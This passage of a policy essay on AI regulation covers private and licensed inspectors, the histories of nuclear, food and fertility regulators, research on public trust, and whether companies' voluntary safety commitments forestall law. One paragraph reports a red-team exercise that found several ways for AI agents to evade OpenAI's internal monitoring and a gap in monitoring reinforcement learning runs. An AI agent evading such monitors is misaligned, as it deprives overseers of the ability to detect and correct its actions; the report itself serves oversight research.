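A private regulator of banks, for example, could build an AI tool that automatically samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build such tools, but they expect competition to encourage private regulators to develop better ones. A private regulator could also work in many countries and adapt its service to each government's goals, which would allow some international coordination without a single set of rules. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulation won't suit every situation. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

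American legislators have taken up a version of the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI developers under a government licence. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that allows up to five of these organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations that report to federal overseers. A Californian bill would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

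### When companies choose their own inspector

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An inspector who failed too many systems could lose customers to a more lenient one, so competition meant to improve inspection could weaken it. The danger would be greatest where certification gives a company legal protection, because the company would have more to gain from a lenient inspector.

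Hadfield and Clark would have the government license the inspectors that companies hire, audit their results and set rules to protect their integrity. Companies could hire only licensed inspectors, and a lenient inspector would risk its licence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?* (2020) quotes their call for a "formal, publicized procedure for regulating the regulator". Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, also defend a role for markets but question whether markets are enough without government.

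This reply depends on the government being able to spot a lenient inspector. It could do so fairly easily for bank fraud, because there are many transactions to count, but much less easily for catastrophic accidents, because they are rare. Suppose a lenient inspector approves systems with a 2 percent chance of causing a major accident each year, and a strict one approves systems with a 0.5 percent chance. After five years, the lenient inspector has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record (0.98⁵) and the strict one about a 98 percent chance (0.995⁵). Their records would usually look the same, even though the lenient inspector had allowed four times as much risk.

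The government could instead test the inspectors by giving them AI systems with known dangerous flaws and checking whether they find the flaws. This would take some technical expertise, but less than inspecting every company directly. The government could also assign inspectors to companies and pay them from a common fee. Companies would then have no way to reward leniency, and inspectors could still compete for work by doing better on the tests.

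AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance. An insurer has to pay for harm from dangers it underestimates, which gives it a better incentive to judge risks carefully than a fee from the developer would. That incentive depends on insurers offering cover, and Parker reports that major insurers are trying to exclude AI's legal risks from corporate policies because those risks are so unclear. Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters, since an insurer can't lose more than it has.

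It is uncertain whether the public would accept licensed private inspectors, because neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Sargent and colleagues offered them as an option. Fathom found that Americans trust independent experts most, which seems encouraging for private inspectors, but people may not regard inspectors as independent if the companies they inspect pay them. Many people might tolerate that arrangement until a serious accident, when the payments would give them an obvious reason to doubt every certificate the inspector had issued.

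## How regulators of earlier technologies lost or kept public trust

A government agency that must both promote an industry and keep it safe has a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food both had this dual role, and both lost public trust in the twentieth century. Parliament gave British fertility medicine a separate regulator early on, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and the field became widely accepted.

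### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: running the nuclear weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) argues that a single agency could not do all three, and that the AEC lost credibility on safety because it put weapons and promotion ahead of protecting the public. Walker and Wellock were historians for the agency that replaced the AEC, so they had some reason to judge it harshly, but the AEC's own records support much of their case.

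The US Atomic Energy Commission told the public that its rules made a serious accident very unlikely, but it never promised that accidents were impossible. In the 1950s, press coverage and the few polls on nuclear power were highly favourable.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concluded that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Before the AEC had decided on the permit, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only on condition of secrecy. It approved construction by three votes to one, provided that the group settled the safety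 questions before starting the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

Congress reacted by making the AEC publish its experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The committee's staff also considered splitting the agency in two, but advised against it because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people.

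By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors so large that the building around them might not contain a meltdown. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 percent, leaving each employee with nearly five times as much work. The AEC also moved money from research on the safety of existing designs to the fast breeder reactor.

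In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test proved little because the model differed so much from a real reactor. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee, because the results could have helped opponents of new plants and weakened support for the breeder reactor. The doubts came out at long public hearings that began in 1972, where some of the AEC's own scientists criticised its position.

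According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power eventually agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over safety the following January, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

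The split did not end the problem. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new regulator. Much of its staff had come from the AEC, and the reorganisation did not change what they had learned to treat as urgent.

Public distrust had other causes besides the conflict of interest, and even a blameless regulator would have faced some of the same opposition. Fallout from weapons tests had made people anxious about radiation by the early 1960s, and protests helped stop planned reactors in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California several years before the cooling tests.

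### Mad cow disease and modified food in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was also responsible for both food safety and the interests of farmers and the food industry. In 1986 government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. A scientific committee judged in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers stressed that the risk was remote, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

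In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a fatal brain disease in ten people. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk was remote, and had banned the most dangerous cattle organs from food in 1989. But they were so worried about overreaction that they campaigned to reassure the public, and people felt betrayed when the reassurances proved wrong. The campaign may also have weakened the ban, since slaughterhouses had little reason to follow it strictly while ministers kept playing down the danger.

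Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the BSE inquiry reported. It took over food safety from the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which critics had considered too close to the food industry. The agency was not led by a minister and could publish its advice even when the government disliked it. The ministry closed the following year. Many Britons now worry that their government is similarly close to technology companies.

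BSE is often blamed for Britain's resistance to genetically modified (GM) food. According to the STEPS Centre's *Safety is just the start if we want good regulation*, food scares had stripped away public trust before the GM controversy began. By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, although regulators had approved the ingredients. In *Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby describes the episode as part of a broader shift from deferring to official judgements to doubting them, which led governments to involve the public more. One result was *GM Nation?*, a national debate that the British government sponsored in 2003.

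BSE cannot fully explain the opposition to GM food. In surveys from around that time, Britain was in the middle of European opinion on GM food, and France, Greece and Luxembourg were more hostile. Ireland and Portugal were fairly positive, though both had more BSE than almost any country except Britain. British shoppers had also bought large quantities of a clearly labelled GM tomato paste for more than two years after the 1996 announcement. It was cheaper than ordinary tomato paste, while most later GM ingredients offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

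### Fertility treatment in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government appointed a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its 1984 report proposed that an independent statutory authority should license every clinic and laboratory, and that nobody should keep an embryo alive for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the first trace of a body axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. A fixed number of days is also easy for an inspector to check and for the public to understand.

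Agreement on embryo research took years. Three members of the committee opposed all such research, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, but the bill ran out of time. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991. By law its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

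The public was assured that embryo research would stop at a stated limit and that crossing the limit would be a crime. Unlike the assurances on nuclear power and beef, this did not require anyone to believe that the research was harmless. Parliament kept the authority after a serious failure. In 2002 a clinic in Leeds was discovered to have used the wrong man's sperm in a couple's treatment, and an official review found weaknesses both at the clinic and in the authority's inspections. In 2015 Parliament gave the authority the power to license a technique that combines genetic material from three people.

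It is hard to tell how much of this acceptance the authority produced. The United States has no comparable national licensing body, yet IVF is widely accepted there too, probably because people in both countries saw healthy children and grateful parents. But since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, while Britain has funded such research under licence. The British authority may therefore have mattered more for embryo research, which offered most people no visible benefit, than for IVF.

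### Where trust in a regulator comes from

The nuclear controversy led psychologists to study trust directly. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He had students rate how 45 invented news reports about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and the bad news generally had much larger effects than the good. An accident, unlike a year of safe operation, is a definite event that makes the news. People also find bad news more believable, and those who distrust an organisation avoid the contact with it that might change their minds. The only report that raised trust substantially described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the power to shut the plant down.

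Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance, because critics can sue, demand documents and publicise whatever they find. An agency that publishes its test results therefore gives its opponents material to use against it. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that hiding the results is worse, because the public then learns about both the problem and the concealment.

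Later studies qualified the asymmetry. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found it again among 396 people in Britain asked about GM food. However, British opinion already leaned against GM food, so bad news may have carried more weight because it confirmed existing beliefs. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which reactions depended on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. This may help explain why the fertility authority survived the Leeds case.

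Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that trust rests on shared values. Most people cannot judge whether a reactor inspector is competent, but they can form an impression of whether she shares their values. On this view, the Atomic Energy Commission's technical skill could not make up for evidence that it cared more about building reactors than about the people near them. The Warnock committee did better by turning a widely shared moral unease into a legal limit. But competence and shared values are hard to separate, because people who credit an organisation with one usually credit it with the other.

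Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, used a survey of 1,001 Swiss adults to test a model of why people accept gene technology. In the model, trust in the institutions that use the technology makes people see more benefit and less risk in it, and these two perceptions then determine acceptance. The model fitted the data very well. Trust was not decisive, however, since women trusted the institutions more than men did but saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less.

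Newer evidence confirms the link between trust and perceived risk but casts doubt on the common explanation that people rely on trust when they know little about a hazard. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards. Those who trusted the authorities saw less risk (standardised coefficient −0.16). But the link was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed (−0.18) than among those who felt uninformed (−0.15), the opposite of what the original study of 90 students had found. Trust in AI's regulator may therefore matter no less to people who have been taught about AI.

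Respondents' confidence in the authorities also varied by technology. It averaged 5.11 for surgery, 4.27 for biotechnology, 3.85 for nuclear power and 2.77 for social media on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants were American online workers and German and Dutch students, so the averages do not represent any country.

### Whether trust comes before acceptance

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, dispute the order that all this research seems to recommend, which is to build a trustworthy regulator and then wait for the public to accept the technology. They used three sets of British survey data on GM food to compare two models. In the causal chain model, which resembles Siegrist's, trust in regulation shapes perceived risk and benefit, which in turn shape acceptance. In the associationist model, people start with a general feeling about GM food, and their views on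 its risks, benefits and regulators all reflect that feeling.

The models predict different patterns of correlation. Suppose the correlation is −0.5 between trust and perceived risk, and −0.6 between perceived risk and acceptance. If trust affects acceptance only through perceived risk, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be 0.30 (−0.5 × −0.6), and the two should be uncorrelated among people who perceive the same risk. If acceptance shapes both trust and perceived risk, those two should be uncorrelated among people who accept GM food to the same degree.

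Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that the data favoured the associationist model, in which trust is a sign that people accept GM food rather than the reason they do. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food also accounted for much of the links between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance.

Survey data of this kind cannot establish the direction of causation, though. If trust made people accept GM food directly, and acceptance then made it seem less risky, the correlation between trust and perceived risk would also disappear among people with equal acceptance. Such results can be evidence against the idea that trust increases acceptance by lowering perceived risk, but they don't show whether trust comes first. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concedes that most studies in the field share this weakness and adds that the importance of trust varies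 by hazard and by group.

*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) describes an experiment that supports Poortinga and Pidgeon more directly. The researchers recorded the attitudes to GM food of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain, then gave them information about GM beer or yoghurt that supposedly came from an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. The source made very little difference to whether people changed their minds. People's existing attitudes to GM food predicted how much they trusted the source.

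The experiment was a weak test of the opposite view, because the information hardly changed anyone's attitude and so left little change for trust to influence. Reading one leaflet also differs from watching an agency for twenty years. The experiment shows that attaching a trusted name to an unpopular product does not make people accept it, but it does not show that a regulator's record is irrelevant.

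The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 provided a test outside the laboratory. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed the same 790 Swiss people five months before the accident and directly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust both fell, although Swiss plant operators and inspectors had done nothing new. The associationist model predicts this, but the Swiss could also have reasoned that Japan's regulators had seemed competent too. People who had trusted more before the accident still trusted more afterwards, which fits both explanations. The paper's model fit the data well, but it assumed that trust shapes perceived risk, so the fit does not show that trust has this effect.

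The evidence best supports the view that trust in a regulator and general feeling about a technology influence each other. Feeling about the technology has more influence when people have little experience of its regulator, as was true of most Britons with GM food and is true of nearly everyone with AI.

### What this would mean for AI

If Poortinga and Pidgeon are right, a new AI agency cannot make people accept AI by presenting itself as trustworthy. Its reputation would depend on AI's reputation. A popular medical assistant would improve the agency's standing and widespread job losses from AI would damage it, even if the agency had no power over either.

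Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, consider what each direction would mean for the European law, then still a proposal. If trust in institutions makes AI's risks acceptable, people must first trust the law. If acceptance comes first, success depends on how AI affects people's lives and on their broader attitude to it. Either way, they see a problem in letting experts, often the developers' own, decide which risks are acceptable, because the public may judge those risks very differently. They also note that the law aims both to increase the use of AI and to control its dangers. The AEC had the same two aims, although a law that states both can still assign their enforcement to separate bodies.

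The studies of GM food measured acceptance of a technology, however, and many people want AI regulated because they do not accept it. The associationist model suggests that these people will distrust any agency that lets AI onto the market, which may be partly why so many Americans demand regulation from a government they doubt. It also suggests that they would trust an agency more after it had blocked something. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read that an agency had either approved or rejected the same AI system after the same tests. The associationist model would be supported if trust depended mainly on whether the decision matched a person's prior view of AI. If a careful procedure earned trust even from people who disliked the decision, a well-run agency would have more influence over its reputation than the model suggests.

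### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Nuclear regulators oversaw large, fixed reactors from a few suppliers. General Electric and Westinghouse led the American market, and every plant needed its own construction permit and operating licence. Only a few companies build advanced AI, but many others adapt it. Laux and colleagues note that providers and users are hard to tell apart when, for example, a user supplies data to train a system. An AI agency may therefore find it harder than the Atomic Energy Commission did to say who is responsible for a failure, and its reputation could suffer from a failure by a company it has never inspected.

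AI also changes faster. The AEC was overwhelmed when annual reactor orders rose from 4 in 1965 to 31 in 1967, and the average permit review grew from about a year to more than 18 months. In that time, an AI company may replace its product several times. The 14-day limit on embryo research, by contrast, could stay the same for decades because embryos develop at the same rate as in 1984. Laux and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to call a complex AI system trustworthy before it goes on sale, and that its trustworthiness has to be re-established through repeated checks. Many AI systems are also too opaque for an inspector to explain a particular decision.

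Patients can decline IVF and shoppers can avoid labelled GM food, but Laux and colleagues point out that citizens often cannot avoid AI when a public service adopts it. Pauer and colleagues found that people who trusted the authorities more tended to perceive less risk, and that this link was stronger among people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard (−0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). The difference is small and came from an unplanned analysis, but it suggests that trust in the regulator could matter more for an algorithm that assesses benefit claims than for a chatbot people can decline to use.

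## Whether companies' own safety measures reduce the demand for law

AI companies publish safety policies, invite outsiders to test their systems and sign voluntary commitments. These measures may make AI safer and may also make a law seem unnecessary. Voluntary action that lowers the demand for binding law is called forestalling, and it can happen whether or not a company intends it.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, explains how companies' own measures could forestall regulation. People want a new law more if they expect it to achieve a lot, and less if they expect it to cost a lot. If they believe companies already do much about a problem, they expect a law to achieve less. They also expect each further improvement to be more expensive, because companies have presumably made the cheap ones already.

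Suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm, and a strict law would cut this to 20 at a cost of 50. The law is worth having because it prevents 80 units. If companies voluntarily cut the harm to 60, the law would prevent only 40 more units, less than its cost. A modest voluntary measure would therefore remove the case for the law, even though it leaves three times as much harm as the law would. Public demand for the law depends on how effective people believe the measure is, so a measure that only looks effective would reduce demand just as much.

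Voluntary safety measures could also raise support for a law. A company that adopts one shows that it considers the problem real and can afford a solution, which may make people wonder why its competitors don't have to do the same.

### Experiments on environmental promises

The main evidence for forestalling comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary programme by the companies and asked again.

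The programmes differed in how many companies took part (all or half) and in how much the companies did. For packaging, the ambitious version was at least 70 percent recycled content and the modest one 30 percent, compared with about 10 percent at many large companies. The other issues included tuna fishing, fuel efficiency, insecticides and wind turbines that kill birds.

The table shows how much each programme changed support for the strict law, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over the three issues each person judged, calculated from the *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018).

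| Group | All companies, ambitious | All companies, modest | Half of companies, ambitious | Half of companies, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| 923 government officials | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

A modest safety measure lowered support for regulation by 9 to 14 points if the whole industry joined, while an ambitious one had little effect if only half the companies took part. The 1,708 voters also responded more to broad programmes than to narrow ones, but they did not distinguish between ambitious and modest measures. Activists distinguished between them somewhat, perhaps because they knew more about what the companies could have done.

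In another experiment, with 608 officials, Malhotra and colleagues varied participation in smaller steps. Support for the law fell by about 3 points when half the companies took part, 5 at 75 percent, 8 at 95 percent and 13 when all did. An industry can therefore lose much of the political benefit if a few companies refuse to join.

Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of how these shifts could affect the balance of political forces. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases without voluntary action, 16 percent with a modest industry-wide programme and 4 percent with an ambitious one. A fairly small loss of support can matter this much when the two sides are nearly evenly matched.

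The experiments probably understate how much a safety programme joined by only half an industry reduces support for regulation. Each person judged a broad and a narrow version of the same programme, and the narrow one looked worse after the broad one. When the researchers used only each person's first issue and first scenario, narrow programmes lowered support by 3 to 8 points. Outside an experiment, people rarely see a version of the same programme that every company has joined.

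The experiments probably overstate how persuasive a real promise would be, because participants had to assume that the companies would do what they said. In the question about wind turbines, they even learned how much bird deaths would fall. Real companies have to convince people that they will keep their promises and that the measures will work.

### When people doubt the companies

Kolcava tested more realistic claims on 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read that retailers were voluntarily reducing plastic waste, or that car importers were reducing emissions. A third group read the same claims followed by a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing (exaggerating how much they do for the environment).

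The companies' claims led people to rate their efforts as stronger, but not as more effective. Support for mandatory reporting and for stricter laws did not change significantly. The experiment could have missed a small effect. For retailers, the results are compatible with a fall in support for mandatory reporting of up to about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Even so, companies seem to have more difficulty forestalling regulation when people have only their word that their measures work.

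The accusation of greenwashing lowered people's ratings of how effective the measures were by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Yet support for either kind of law was no higher than among people who had read the neutral text. Kolcava suggests that many people already had firm opinions about plastic waste, and average support for a law against it was high to begin with, at 5.11 out of 7. People who read the accusation also placed more responsibility on consumers, so some may have decided to shop differently instead of demanding a law.

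People on the left became less supportive of regulation after reading about the companies' efforts, while people on the right became slightly more supportive, though the increase could be due to chance. The greenwashing accusation raised support mainly among people on the right and those less concerned about the environment. These groups had more room to change their minds, since the left already supported regulation and may have suspected greenwashing all along.

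Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found more direct evidence against the idea that companies' own measures reduce demand for law. In two studies, they tested whether a company's announcement that it would adopt a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, changed support for a law requiring it. Such announcements could increase support, depending on people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements to promote a law.

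These results need not contradict the environmental experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require all companies to do what some already did, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary measure, such as a ban on packaging that companies had offered to recycle. A voluntary measure may therefore increase support for making it compulsory but reduce support for anything stricter.

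If AI companies voluntarily test their systems, people may become more willing to require testing but less willing to let an agency license developers or block releases. Companies could then sincerely welcome regulation and still benefit from having made stricter rules less likely.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The best-known set of voluntary AI measures dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test systems before release, share information about risks, label AI-generated images and sound, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. On paper, the commitments were an interim measure, since the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations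 on the same issues came into force.

Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports a poll of 1,000 adults taken within days of the first announcement of the companies' commitments. Seventy-seven percent supported a commitment to security testing, and 71 percent wanted Congress to make the commitments legally binding. Among people who had recently used an AI chat program, 67 percent trusted the companies to keep their word and 80 percent wanted a law. At least 47 percent of these users (67 + 80 − 100) therefore trusted the companies to keep their word and still wanted a law, although the sample included only about 150 such users.

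In August, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Fifty-six percent supported a federal agency to do so and 14 percent did not. Support might have been even higher without the announcement. Neither this poll nor the Ipsos poll rules that out, because no pollster had asked the same questions beforehand.

Trust in AI companies appeared to rise between Ipsos's June and July polls, but differences between the polls could easily account for much of the increase. In *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), the June survey, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to develop their systems responsibly. In the July poll, 48 percent trusted technology companies to uphold their commitment to do so. The June survey selected people at random, while the July poll relied on volunteers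 and other online recruits. The July question also asked people to agree with a positive statement about a promise the companies had just made.

Only 32 percent of Americans knew about the commitments, which would have limited any forestalling. If knowing about an industry-wide promise lowered a person's support for a strict law by 14 points, average support would fall by only about 4.5 points. Legislators and activists are much more likely to have heard of such a promise, and the environmental experiments suggest that they respond to it too. Forestalling could therefore weaken the push for an AI law in Congress without much effect on national polls.

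Public opinion on AI is also lopsided. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 65 percent of voters chose required safety review and 22 percent chose voluntary review. If 14 points moved from required to voluntary review, required review would still lead by 51 to 36 percent. Companies' voluntary measures are more likely to forestall laws with less support, such as a ban on building more powerful systems.

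### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own employees. The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, while Apple scored 13 percent.

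Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero and an average of about 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7, the average cannot exceed 20.8.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company met the criterion of supporting initiatives to help citizens understand what AI can and cannot do.

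Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had made public, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and keep the details secret for good reason, so a score of 53 percent does not mean that the companies broke almost half of their promises. The scores were generous in other respects. Several companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they did not make systems that produce either.

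Many companies signed the commitments, but the evidence that they acted on them was uneven. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Someone who saw only the list of signatories would have overestimated how much the industry had changed. Forestalling does the most harm in this situation, because people may drop their support for a law in return for measures that many companies have not shown they have taken.

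Even the list of signatories was incomplete, since it left out Elon Musk's company xAI and all Chinese developers. In the environmental experiments, the researchers defined the industry and described participation as a share of it, but it is unclear which companies people would count as the AI industry. An American who thinks of AI as ChatGPT and Gemini might consider 16 signatories to be the whole industry, but someone worried about competition with China would not.

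Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which would have applied whether or not its competitors paused too. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors, who may still build the same dangerous system. This is as much a reason for a law that binds all developers as it is for a company to abandon its promise.

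### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Companies have since given outsiders more chances to check their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

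OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies addresses a weakness of self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that self-regulation relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Some technical safeguards mean little unless a trusted third party certifies them, so a company's own assurance is not enough. But embedded evaluators work under an agreement with the company and lack the legal powers of a bank examiner.

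The publication limits have already affected what the public can learn. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusion, and it said an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, but readers had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

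Malhotra argues that outside auditors matter because people pay more attention to how many companies join a voluntary programme than to what the companies do. If evaluators confirm that a company's safeguards work, people have a better reason to think a law is unnecessary, but if they find serious gaps, legislators have a better reason to pass one. Demand for law would then depend more on how safe the companies actually are, provided that they cannot withhold unfavourable findings.

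One AI experiment suggests that unfavourable findings would influence people more than favourable ones. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine that they worked at a company and had come to believe that its largest AI model had experiences of its own. Support for the company's project was 42 percent among people told nothing about safeguards against suffering in the model, 48 percent among those told that safeguards existed, and 21 percent among those told that there were none. Each group had about 250 people, and the difference between 42 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The experiment measured support for a project, not for a law, and suffering in AI is a very different concern from public safety. Still, it suggests that a company gains little from announcing a safeguard that people may already expect, and could lose a lot if an evaluator reports that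 the safeguard is missing.

Critics can also attack a company's safety reputation directly. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitments. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

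The statement resembles the accusation in Kolcava's experiment, which damaged people's view of the companies' measures without raising support for a law. It may have just as little effect on support for AI regulation, because most Americans already want more regulation and, as Verasight found, many suspect that AI companies propose rules mainly for their own benefit. The range of signatories could help it reach people who usually dismiss warnings about AI. But criticism of one company can lead people to prefer another company's products instead of demanding rules for all companies.

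### The companies' case for acting first

Companies can argue that voluntary measures produce the knowledge that a good law needs. A legislature that required testing before anyone knew how to test for dangerous abilities might write a poor method into law. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can work across countries with different legal systems. Dana and Nadler cite research finding that self-regulation can also cost less than public regulation under certain conditions, but companies must make a genuine effort.

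Legislatures could learn from outside testing of companies' safety measures. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A legislature that knew about this gap could require every developer to monitor these runs.

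The commitments of 2023 were less useful in this respect. They were so vague that Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements. A law with similar wording would leave companies and courts unsure what it required. The White House also created no way to check what the companies did, so after more than a year there was little public evidence about which practices worked. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and commitments like these would be easier to turn into law.

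The argument about knowledge therefore supports voluntary measures as preparation for a law, as long as companies publish what they learn. It does not show how long the preparation should last, and a company that prefers no law can always say that more research is needed. A legislature could limit the delay by setting a safety target with a deadline and adopting binding rules that take effect if companies miss it. Companies would then have a reason to make their own measures work, and voters could let them try without giving up the law. Kolcava recommends a similar approach to environmental policy, with public targets backed by enforceable provisions.

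### How to test forestalling for AI

No experiment has tested whether AI companies' safety measures lower support for AI law. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, people were asked to choose between rules written by governments and rules written by companies, but the study did not test whether their opinions changed after companies took safety measures.

Researchers could adapt the environmental experiments. One group would read nothing about voluntary measures, and eight others would each read about a different version of a promise by AI companies to test their most capable systems. The versions would combine three features:

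- **Participation.** Either all the leading developers have joined or only half of them have.
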